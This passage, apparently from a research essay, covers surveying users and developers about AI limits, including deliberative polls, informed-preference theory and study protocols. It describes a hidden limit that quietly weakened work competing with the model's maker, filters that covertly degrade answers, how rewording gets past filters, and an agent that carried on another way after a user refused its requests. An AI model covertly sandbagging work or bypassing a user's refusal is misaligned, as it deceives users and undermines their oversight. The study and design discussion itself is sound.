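Participants cared about being told even before they discussed anything. They initially rated the use of past conversations 1.8 to 3.2 points higher if the user knew about it than if she didn't, and after deliberation the gap was 2.8 to 3.9 points. Deliberation strengthened an objection to concealment that an ordinary survey would have found. But participants were judging a practice described to them, and people who discovered that a chatbot had used their own conversations might have reacted more strongly.

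Most other opinions changed less. In Germany, the largest difference from the control group was a rise of 1.01 points for the proposal that chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Across 36 proposals in four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. Chang and colleagues argue that an opinion that survives all the counterarguments is also a considered judgement. That seems right, though with a few hundred people in each group, some modest changes could have gone undetected.

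After discussion, people were also less keen on constant reminders. The share who wanted a chatbot to say in every reply that it was a bot fell from 34% to 19% among Americans and from 22% to 6% among Spaniards. More people came to favour occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. In all four countries, no more than 5% ended up thinking a notice was unnecessary. A company that asked people only before the discussion might have built a notice that many users would find tiresome, though these figures don't subtract the control group's changes.

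### Forums on AI agents and glasses

The next forum, in October 2024, was about *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and another 1,033 formed the control group, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), reports that participants wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembered their past behaviour, and were less comfortable with agents completing tasks in ways they couldn't see. After deliberating, fewer people agreed that proactive agents are intrusive. The summary lists preferences among the 19 proposals but doesn't include how far each rating moved.

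In November 2025, six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, supported a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before finalising an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred it to ask about their culture instead of guessing from location or language. These summaries give no ratings and mention no control group, so they show what participants wanted at the end but not how much the discussion had changed their views.

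Ratings are available from a separate forum that Meta held that month with 319 Americans, about glasses with a built-in AI assistant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports these changes, among others:

| Proposal | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 6.53 | 7.83 | +1.30 |
| There should be no rules on using the glasses in public | 4.24 | 3.20 | −1.04 |
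| The glasses should always process the surroundings and decide alone what to record | 3.12 | 2.35 | −0.76 |
| The glasses should decide what to record but ask first | 5.57 | 5.61 | +0.04 |

In the last row, support rose from 41% to 46% and opposition rose from 29% to 33%, because the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 4%. The row appears to show no change because some people formed a preference in favour during the forum and others formed one against.

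A control group answered both surveys about the glasses, but the report compares the two groups only as they were before the event, so some of these changes might have happened without the discussion.

### Better informed about what?

During the glasses forum, the share of participants who could identify the correct definition of an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact, rose from 38% to 55%. The share who could say what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%. A person can have a sensible view about hidden recording without knowing how a model works, but she might need more technical knowledge to judge a company's claim that a limit must be hidden to work well.

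A change of opinion is also poor evidence that somebody has thought about an issue, since everyone in a group could simply drift towards the average. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, look for a different sign, which is whether people change places with one another. They use a measure called Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of people. If no two people gave equal ratings, the formula is:

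τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose four people give short answers ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 before a discussion. If their ratings afterwards are 3, 4, 5 and 6, all six pairs of people keep their order and τ = 1. If their ratings are instead 4, 3, 6 and 5, two pairs swap and τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. The later ratings have the same average and spread in both cases, even though the order changed only in the second.

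In the 2023 forum, deliberation produced more reordering than answering twice without discussion on 93% of the questions. In an earlier forum about virtual worlds, the figure was 97%. Participants' opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others, while opinions in the control groups tended to move closer together without any discussion.

This suggests that participants did more than drift towards the middle. But reordering doesn't prove careful thought, because people who became confused and answered at random would also change places. Better evidence comes from a third event, where Goyal and colleagues compared opinions with transcripts from 116 discussion groups. Groups that expressed more support for a proposal shifted further towards it, especially when members gave reasons and examples. New information did not strengthen the link in the same way. Members who stayed silent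 on the subject shifted almost as much. It isn't clear from the transcripts whether the reasons caused these shifts, because groups that argued well may have differed in other ways.

### Rating the consequences before choosing

A deliberative poll is expensive, and a confident speaker can sway a small group. The *Information-Choice Questionnaire* gives people information and makes them use it, without discussion. Neijens, de Ridder and Saris (1992), in *An instrument for collecting informed opinions*, describe the first version, which they designed for a Dutch national debate on nuclear power.

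Respondents had to choose three of six energy options, such as using more coal, building nuclear plants or saving energy. Any three would meet the country's needs. For each option, a card listed six to nine consequences, including experts' disagreements about them. Respondents first crossed out the consequences they thought unimportant. They then rated the size of each remaining advantage or disadvantage with a number, where 400 meant "neither great nor small". They added up the advantages and disadvantages of each option separately before choosing.

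In May 1983, interviewers left the booklet with 1,574 people for a week. Although the questionnaire was laborious, about four in five completed every task. People with less education were somewhat less likely to finish. Of those who finished, 68% chose the three options with the best totals on their own ratings, compared with the 5% expected if people had chosen at random from the 20 possible combinations.

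That consistency doesn't prove that the information persuaded them. Someone who already opposed nuclear power might have rated all its consequences badly, and her choice would match her ratings whatever the card contained. Respondents do seem to use the information, since people who receive different facts make different choices, so whoever writes the cards has some power over the result. In the Dutch debate, a steering committee of respected people from different sides had the final say on the wording.

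The method has remained useful for technical subjects. In *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands*, 995 people used it to compare seven ways of cutting carbon dioxide emissions, including wind power and capturing and storing the gas.

A researcher could adapt it to short answers. One user's ratings might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages | Total |
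|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers to everything | Saves the most electricity (400), quick to read (300) | Leaves out detail she needs (900) | −200 |
| Short answers to simple questions only | Saves some electricity (200), quick to read (300) | Sometimes misjudges which questions are simple (200) | +300 |
| No limit | Full detail (500) | Uses the most electricity (300) | +200 |

An ordinary survey would record only that she prefers the second option. This one also shows that missing detail bothers her more than twice as much as the electricity saving pleases her, so doubling the saving would not make the first option her favourite. If she chose "no limit" despite her totals, the researcher could ask what the cards left out.

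### Thinking with a chatbot first

People may benefit from thinking about an issue before discussing it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group had a text discussion about one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition.

Everyone first read a neutral introduction and gave an opinion. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

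Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. A language model scored the discussions on criteria such as whether people justified their views and respected counterarguments. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone did not measurably improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

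The chatbot changed when people moved, but not how far they moved in total.

| Average change on a seven-point scale | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first answer to just before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| From the first answer to the end | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Before the discussion, 30% of the chatbot group had changed their rating, compared with 17% of the people who had only watched an unrelated video. The 17% is another sign of how much answers vary even when people haven't been given a reason.

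Better discussion therefore didn't change people's opinions more, or in a different direction. If informed preferences deserve more weight because people reasoned well, researchers need to assess the reasoning itself, because they can't infer its quality from the size of the shift.

Talking to a chatbot may reproduce part of the effect of a deliberative poll. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss policies with one of six language models for about ten minutes. All 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, including 34 from Meta's 2023 forum. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the chats. People who chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

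However, differences of opinion between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the deliberative polls but stayed about the same after the chats. This may be because participants in the polls heard from people on the other side. Similar shifts in opinion also don't show that the chatbots were impartial, since a chatbot and a set of briefing materials could share the same bias.

### Paying people to find out what they want

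Deliberative polls give people information. An alternative from economic theory is to give people a reason to look for it themselves. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) starts from the premise that learning what you want takes effort. A user can't know how much she would value longer answers until she has used them for a while, and a survey gives her little reason to make that effort.

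Economists often use the *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure* to measure how much people value something. A person names the most she would pay, and the researcher draws a price at random. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her figure, and otherwise buys nothing. Her best strategy is to name her true maximum. If longer answers are worth £8 a month to her and she says £10, she may have to pay £9. If she says £6, she may miss the chance to buy them for £7.

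The procedure rewards her for reporting her current estimate honestly, but gives her little reason to improve it. Suppose longer answers are equally likely to be worth £2 or £14 to her, so her best guess is £8. The price can be anything from £0 to £16. If she acts on a value of *v*, her expected gain is *v*² / 32.

Without finding out: 8² / 32 = £2.00

After finding out: ½ × (2² / 32) + ½ × (14² / 32) = £3.13

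Finding out is worth £1.13. If it takes a week of trying both settings, she will probably stick with her guess.

Camara and colleagues add a bet. Before naming her own figure, each participant predicts the average figure that the whole group will name, and the researcher pays more for accurate predictions. One suitable rule is:

Payment = A − k × (prediction − actual average)²

With this rule, an honest best guess earns the most on average, and a larger *k* makes accuracy more valuable.

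Researchers can get people to investigate their own preferences by rewarding them for predicting other people's, because people's values are often related. If longer answers are useful either to most people or to hardly anyone, a user who discovers that they are worth £14 to her has learned something about everybody else. With enough money at stake, she will investigate her own preference until doing so no longer helps her predict the group's. The errors that remain in people's estimates of their own values are then unrelated to one another, so they cancel out in a large group.

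The guarantees depend on which *equilibrium* people end up in. An equilibrium is a situation where nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. Everybody investigates in a good equilibrium, but in a bad one everybody expects the others to say £8, so they all bet on £8 and say £8 without trying anything.

Camara and colleagues prove three main results:

- **Average value.** In good equilibria, the method finds the average that people would have reported if they had all known their own values. In bad ones, its estimate is still no worse than that of somebody who knew the participants' initial beliefs but asked them nothing. The ordinary procedure can do worse than this even in good equilibria.
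- **Other statistics.** For many other quantities, no method can promise even the weaker result in every equilibrium. One example is how many people would buy a product at a fixed price.
- **Choosing for a group.** With suitable payments, a similar method can choose between two options. In good equilibria it very probably picks the one with the greater total value, and in bad ones it does no worse than a choice based on initial beliefs. Under stronger assumptions, people can simply bet on the margin of a majority vote and then vote.

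A company that wants to know what *share* of its users would accept a limit therefore gets much less help than one that wants the average value of removing it. The theorems also assume that the researcher can recruit unlimited people and spend unlimited money. They apply to people who maximise their gains, and real participants might put their effort into guessing what others will say instead of trying the longer answers.

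### Why an informed preference might have more authority

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person's good depends on what she wants now or on what she would want if she knew more. The economist John Harsanyi drew this distinction in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). A person's *manifest* preferences are the ones she shows in her behaviour, even if they rest on mistakes. Her *true* preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thought public policy should serve people's true preferences.

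Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Suppose a user wants longer answers because she thinks the short ones show that the assistant has nothing more to say. Her desire fails Brandt's test if it disappears once she fully takes in the real reason for the short answers, but passes if she still wants longer ones for her work.

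In his version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks what a fully informed person would want for her ordinary self, with that self's limited knowledge. This avoids the problem that a fully informed person might have no use for an AI assistant's explanations, since she would already know everything. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, but a better-informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids, which are easier to digest.

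These theories support giving weight to a preference formed after disclosure, at least when the disclosure corrects a factual mistake. They don't show that any particular survey has found a fully informed preference. Participants have far less than full information after a weekend of discussion, and even less after a single sentence about electricity.

### Does information change the person?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel questions whether full information is possible. To compare two lives fairly, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, but living one changes how the other feels. A user who has had long, patient answers for a year will find short ones more abrupt than someone who has only had short ones. Trying the two styles in the opposite order might produce a different preference, and neither order is obviously correct.

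Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much information could turn someone into a different kind of person. If so, it isn't clear why the original person should accept the new one's wishes as a guide to her own good. A user who spent months studying data centres might become a campaigner against AI. Her new preference would be well informed but might have little authority over what she wanted for herself before.

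This objection seems fairly weak for a length limit, because learning how much electricity an answer uses doesn't transform anyone's character. The objection is stronger when the information comes with long experience, such as a month of conversations with a companion chatbot that has been shaping what its user enjoys.

The choice of information is a bigger problem for these studies. A company could truthfully tell one group of users that short answers cut electricity use by 30%, and another that the saving on one answer would run an LED bulb for a few seconds. Both groups would then have "informed" preferences, and they would probably differ. Even a balanced list of arguments depends on somebody's view of which arguments are worth including.

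Meta's forums used outside committees to reduce this problem. Still, in the glasses forum 20% of participants agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence the group. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before. They may have learned about real benefits, or the materials may have been more favourable to AI than their authors realised. To check this for short answers, a researcher could ask a critic of the company and an employee to write separate briefings, and give each briefing to a random half of the participants. If the two halves ended up with very different preferences, the researcher could not call either result *the* informed preference.

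Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further and argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. Polls, deliberative polls and AI summaries all depend on choices about the questions, the options and how to combine answers. A deliberative poll reports what a hypothetical, better-informed public would think, usually about a fixed list of options. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using such results to help people decide on a direction, and they warn against making them binding.

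This counts against describing the second answer as the real preference people already had when they gave the first. But some procedures are still better than others. If people accept a limit because they believe a false claim about it, correcting the claim improves their answer, whatever one thinks about the collective will.

### What the first answer still measures

A user's first answer records what the behaviour is like for someone who hasn't heard the reason for it, and she can't give that answer again once she knows the reason. Suppose she says that the AI's short replies feel curt and leave out steps she needs. Learning that short replies save electricity may persuade her to put up with them, but the steps are still missing. Her second answer reflects both the inconvenience and her approval of the purpose, so a company that kept only that answer might never fix the inconvenience.

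The first answer is also a better guide to how most users will feel. Only about 9% of the people in the first survey for Meta's 2023 forum went on to take part. Suppose 35% of users favour a length limit at first and 60% do after deliberation. If the company's explanation reaches 30% of its users and works as well as a weekend of discussion, overall support would be:

0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 42.5%

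If a company reported 60%, that figure wouldn't describe its actual users. Even 42.5% may be too high, because real notices probably persuade fewer people than a weekend of deliberation does.

First answers also matter for consent. If most people would have objected to a practice before hearing the reason for it, the company can't defend having hidden it by pointing out that they accepted it later. They accepted it after hearing a reason and having a chance to discuss it, and the company originally gave them neither.

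How much weight to give people's preferences before and after they learn the reason depends on the decision. For a setting that affects only one user, such as the length of the answers she gets, her experience should usually come first, and a company can offer the reason and let her choose. A limit that applies to everyone can help or harm people who may never use the assistant, and a company can learn very little about those effects from a user's first impression of an answer. An informed preference should count for more there, provided that the company isn't the only one choosing the information.

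## How should users and developers be asked about AI safety measures?

Surveys of users should have separate questions about a rule for every AI company and a limit in the user's own assistant, and should tell users what they would give up under each. Researchers need to watch developers work as well as survey them, because many developers say they worry about what AI systems might do but approve the systems' actions without looking closely.

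Suppose the user in the earlier examples asks her assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and gets only a vague warning. The company limits what the assistant says about toxic gases so that nobody can use its answers to make one. A survey about this limit is harder to design than one about short answers.

One difficulty is that the limit inconveniences the user but mostly protects strangers. Shortening answers to save electricity also benefits other people, but every short answer saves a little. By contrast, nearly everyone who asks about cleaning products has an innocent reason, so nearly everyone who meets the limit is right to think it wasn't needed in their case.

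The harm is also rare and disputed. Researchers can measure how much electricity short answers save and compare the figure with users' guesses, but nobody can measure how many poisonings a limit has prevented. Researchers can therefore calculate only how far people move towards someone's estimate, not how far they move towards the truth, and they must tell participants whose estimate it is.

The company may also benefit from the limit, for instance by avoiding lawsuits. The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 applied to work that could compete with Anthropic's own. Some critics called it "secret sabotage", according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

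Unlike a limit that saves electricity, a safety limit may work less well when people know about it, because an attacker who sees that it has blocked a request knows to try different words.

### A rule for everyone and a limit in one's own assistant

People in many countries say they want AI rules to put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* a conjoint experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and in whether the rules would be national or international.

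People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. The gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It also understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. In those pairs, a safety proposal could only beat another safety proposal. If *p* is the share of people who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

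0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56

This gives *p* ≈ 0.61, so about six in ten people chose safety over innovation when they had to pick one.

The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China the result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. People who saw AI as risky favoured safety more strongly. People with high levels of education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured it less strongly, which may be relevant to surveys of developers.

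Participants judged rules for society and gave up nothing themselves, so these results don't show that six in ten people would accept a safety limit in their own assistant. Both aims were also attractive, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated each proposal separately. Someone who chose safety in every pair might still be annoyed when her own assistant refuses to answer a question about bleach.

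As with short answers, she could sensibly support a general rule and still reject the limit for herself. With safety she has another reason to do so, because if only one company limits answers about toxic gases, an attacker can use another company's assistant, and her inconvenience may protect nobody. A law that covers every company would leave the attacker fewer alternatives. One company's short answers, by contrast, save electricity whatever its competitors do.

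A survey should therefore ask about the law, the company and the respondent's own choice, with the same cost each time.

| What it measures | Wording |
|---|---|
| Support for a general rule | "Should the law require every AI company to limit answers about making toxic gases, if this also meant vaguer answers to about 1 in 100 harmless questions about household chemicals?" |
| Support for one company's limit | "Should this company set that limit even if other companies do not?" |
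| Acceptance in one's own assistant | "If two assistants were otherwise the same, would you choose the one with this limit or the one without it?" |

Someone who has just supported the law may feel obliged to choose the assistant with the limit. The researcher can check for this by asking the questions in random order and comparing the answers of people who saw each question first.

### What people assume when they hear nothing

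People who hear nothing about safeguards may assume they exist. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested this in May 2024 with AI researchers and members of the American public. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had *subjective experience*, the capacity to perceive and feel. They then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

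Some participants read nothing more. Others read either that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences for the AI less likely, or that it had none.

| Average support | No information | Safeguards | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.60 |
| Public | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.70 |

Telling AI researchers about the safeguards made almost no difference to their support, but telling them there were none lowered it by 1.12 points. The simplest explanation is that many of them had already assumed there were safeguards. Members of the public may have been less likely to assume this, since hearing about safeguards raised their support by 0.21 points. But that difference could be due to chance, and hearing that there were none lowered their support by much more, 0.74 points.

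Bad news may also affect people more than good news. Someone who reads that a company has no safeguards may conclude it is reckless in other ways too. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the people who received no information what they had assumed.

The safeguards in this experiment protected the AI and didn't require participants to give anything up. A limit on answers about toxic gases protects people but makes the assistant less useful, so the experiment doesn't show how much support such a limit would get. In the same survey, 85% of the public and 68% of the AI researchers agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now. That result doesn't show it either, because Dreksler and colleagues didn't specify whom the safeguards would protect or what people would have to give up for them.

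As with the reason for short answers, people who already assume that a limit exists learn nothing from hearing about it. Researchers should therefore begin a survey by asking, "As far as you know, are there subjects on which this assistant limits its answers? If so, which?" They can then separately analyse the people who assume there are no limits.

### Describing the danger

A company that explains a safety limit has to describe the harm the limit is meant to prevent, and this may make people doubt that the harm can be prevented. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read extracts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, they answered questions about safety testing, such as how far it can prevent people from using an AI system for harmful purposes. Their confidence in testing fell,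 and the researchers calculated that the data were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it hadn't.

We can be less sure than that figure suggests that the articles caused the fall. All participants answered one set of questions about testing before reading and a different set afterwards, so the second set may simply have drawn more doubtful answers. Another 718 people answered the same two sets before and after reading neutral articles. Comparing the changes in the two groups would have been a better test, but Hou and colleagues tested only whether the change among the 97 differed from zero. The evidence is better for a question about AI's overall effect on society, because its wording was the same both times. People answered it less positively after reading about the risks.

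Some of the neutral articles described AI in human terms, for example by mentioning how models "think", while others avoided such language. This difference in style had little effect on people's confidence in testing. A company explaining a safety limit should therefore worry more about which facts it includes than about whether its assistant sounds like a person.

A user's support for a limit depends on how likely she thinks the harm is and how much of it she thinks the limit prevents. Suppose she first believes there is a 10% chance of a serious attack in the next ten years and that the limit would halve it. After reading a frightening explanation, she believes the chance is 20% but that the limit would reduce it by only a quarter. In both cases she thinks the limit lowers the chance by 5 percentage points, so her support may stay the same even though both beliefs changed. A survey can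 detect this only if it asks separately how likely she thinks an attack is and how much she thinks the limit would reduce that chance.

### Why developers need different questions

A user who gets a vague answer about cleaning products can look up the details elsewhere in a minute. A developer may lose hours if his AI system refuses a step halfway through a job. If he has built a product on the company's model, his customers face the same restrictions.

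A developer also knows more about AI than an ordinary user, so he may learn nothing new from an explanation that surprises the user. He may also be able to find a way round the limit, and he may compete with the company. When Anthropic added the hidden limit to Fable 5, its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, according to the system card passage that Ready quotes. A developer who resents that rule may find it hard to judge the safety reason on its merits.

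Recent surveys of developers have focused on *coding agents*, AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before a risky step such as deleting files. These requests are a visible safety measure with an obvious purpose, so they give some evidence of what people do when they already know the reason for an interruption.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 63% of 203 developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without reviewing it closely. So did 61% of those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote.

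Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also get more approval requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The difference doesn't show that learning about a problem makes developers careless, but an experiment could test that by telling a random half of them about a real incident and comparing what the two halves approve over the next week.

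People tire of repeated permission requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Salerno and colleagues warn companies not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. They cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. This high approval rate does not mean that developers would be happy to do without the requests. Of the people surveyed, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive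 code. These developers seem to want fewer requests about routine steps and reliable ones about serious steps.

Many also want better ways to monitor agents. Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. The two surveys had different participants, which may explain some of the difference. Developers may also want records that current tools don't provide, or may like the idea of records more than they would use them.

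Developers accept some limits on agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more independence, and in more than half of the responses, they asked for agents whose actions are restricted, easy to observe or possible to undo. But these limits protect the developers' own work, and developers can usually adjust them. Neither study asked about refusals, or about limits that an agent's maker imposes to protect other people, so the results can't show how developers would react to those.

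### A protocol for users

The four-group survey about short answers separated a limit's existence, its purpose and its concealment. A survey about a safety limit also needs to vary the cost and who gives the reason. For the limit on toxic gases, it could go as follows:

1. A random sample of users, including people who have never noticed a limit, put ten set questions about household chemicals to the assistant. The limit affects two of the answers. A random half of the participants see a notice when this happens.
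2. They say what limits they think the assistant has, and whether they are for or against it continuing to answer such questions in the same way (from 1 to 7).
3. They read a short description of the limit, which varies at random as shown below.
4. They answer the 1-to-7 question again, then rate how likely the harm is and how much of it the limit prevents. Last come the questions about the law, the company and their own choice of assistant.

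| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | "About 1 in 500 harmless questions about household chemicals get a vaguer answer." | "About 1 in 50 harmless questions about household chemicals get a vaguer answer." |
| Purpose | "One aim is to protect people from accidents at home." | "One aim is to stop people from making poisons to harm others." |
| Who gives the reason | The company | An independent organisation that has tested the limit |
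| Visibility | "The assistant tells you when the limit affects an answer." | "The assistant does not tell you when the limit affects an answer." |

Every description given to participants has to be true. The researcher therefore needs a strict and a narrow version of the limit, each with and without notices, and an independent organisation that has tested them. Both of the purposes described must be genuine aims of the limit. Participants should be given questions that nobody needs answered at home, because a vague reply could leave out a warning.

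These features produce 16 combinations, but each feature splits the whole sample in half, so 784 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for any one feature if each person answers once. Another 392 people could read about the limit without being told its purpose, and 392 more could serve as a re-asked control group, for a total of 1,568. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another, such as whether the source matters more when the cost is high, would take about four times as many people in the main part of the survey.

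| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Acceptance falls sharply when the limit affects 1 in 50 harmless questions instead of 1 in 500 | The company should work on making the limit more precise before it works on explaining it. |
| People accept the limit when it protects them at home, but not when it protects strangers | A company that protects strangers at its customers' expense may lose business, so a regulator may need to make the rule general. |
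| The reason persuades people only when the independent organisation gives it | Users doubt the company's motives, and outside testing may do more than a longer explanation. |
| People prefer the strict limit with notices to the narrow one without them | Users will put up with more vague answers in return for knowing when the limit applies. |
| Most people support the law but choose the assistant without the limit | A regulator shouldn't take customers' choices as opposition to a general rule. |

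The choice between a strict, visible limit and a narrow, hidden one resembles the choice Anthropic faced with Fable 5. Before launch, a company could learn which kind of limit its users prefer, instead of guessing from a protest afterwards.

It is harder to give people real choices about safety measures than about the length of answers. If a limit prevents serious harm, the researcher can't offer participants an assistant without it. She can still let them choose for a month between versions the company considers safe, such as the strict one with notices and the narrow one without them.

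### A protocol for developers

Researchers should recruit developers through verified accounts or professional contacts, because open surveys that pay participants attract unreliable answers. Wu and colleagues received 583 responses and kept 203. They excluded 251 because people had finished too quickly, and all of those people had been recruited through social media posts and referrals. They also rejected an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it.

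An outside team should run the study, so that developers can criticise the company without worrying about their accounts. The sample should include customers of rival companies and people who work on openly available models. At the end, the team should ask participants in confidence whether their work competes with the company's, so that it can report competitors' answers separately.

Participants would spend two hours with a coding agent on an isolated copy of a software project. The agent limits its help with finding ways to break into software, which attackers could misuse but which developers also need for testing their own products. The researcher varies four features at random:

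| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The limit interrupts the work about once an hour | The limit interrupts the work about five times an hour |
| Purpose | "One aim is to keep the agent from damaging your own systems." | "One aim is to stop attackers from using the agent against other people." |
| Who gives the reason | The company | An outside security laboratory that has examined the limit |
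| Visibility | The agent declines the step and says so | The agent gives weaker help without a notice |

After the first hour, developers say whether they support or oppose keeping the agent as it is, and what they think caused any failures. They then read about the limit and its purpose, answer the first question again, and choose between two settings for the second hour. A randomly chosen half of the developers read about something unrelated instead, and learn about the limit only at the end. Nobody should use the resulting software, because the hidden version of the limit may have left mistakes in it.

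The agent's records matter as much as the developers' answers, because they show how much time each developer lost, whether he opened the details of a permission request, and whether he tried to get around the limit. The researcher can also include one request that is clearly unrelated to the task, such as permission to read a folder of fake passwords. If a developer approves it, he probably isn't reading the requests, and his other approvals are weak evidence of what he wants.

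When a user turns down a request, the agent should ask whether the user objects to that step or to the whole approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his wishes.

Different results would point to different remedies. If developers lose much more time when the limit is hidden, and blame their own code for the failures, the company should add notices even if the explanation changes nobody's mind. If they accept one interruption an hour but object to five, whatever the purpose, the number of interruptions is the problem. If competitors reject the limit under every condition while other developers accept it once the outside laboratory gives the reason, a regulator would have grounds to examine the limit's effect on competition separately from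 its effect on safety.

A company could rarely afford to run the study with 784 developers. With 200 developers, 100 for each version of a feature, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. It would therefore be best at finding large problems, such as hours wasted on a hidden limit. A questionnaire using the same descriptions could test for smaller differences in opinion.

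### Describing a limit whose details must stay private

A company can tell people that a safety limit exists, what it is for and which subjects it covers without helping an attacker much. Disclosing the exact rules, or notifying users each time the limit applies, would help an attacker more.

Suppose a filter misses 5% of reworded requests. An attacker who sees a refusal each time he is caught can keep rewording his request, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company instead secretly weakens its answers to the requests it catches, just as many attempts get through, but the attacker may not be able to tell which answer is the good one. Innocent users also can't tell whether their answers have been weakened. The company could show notices and still keep some of this protection, for instance by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger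 the filter.

Asking users only whether they want a notice is therefore misleading, because most will see no reason to say no. The question should include the drawback, with figures if possible. A company has an interest in exaggerating that drawback, so the figures should come from outside testers. They could try to defeat the safety measure with and without the notice, then publish their success rates but not their methods.

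The description that participants read should also admit that it is incomplete. For the limit on toxic gases, an honest text might be:

"This assistant limits its answers about making toxic gases, partly to prevent attacks. It also gives vaguer answers to about 1 in 100 harmless questions about household chemicals, without telling you. We do not publish the exact rules because people could use them to get round the limit."

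The text covers everything that affects an ordinary user, including the lack of a notice, and leaves out only what would help someone get around the limit. Some people will like the limit less because the company keeps the rules private. The researcher should record that reaction, since customers would have it too. If she left out the last sentence, participants would be judging the company as more open than it is.

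She could also tell a random half of the participants, truthfully, that an independent organisation has confirmed that the private rules match the description. If this raises acceptance, outside review can partly make up for what the company can't publish. If it makes no difference, participants may not trust the reviewer, or they may object to the limit itself, and she should ask a follow-up question to find out which.
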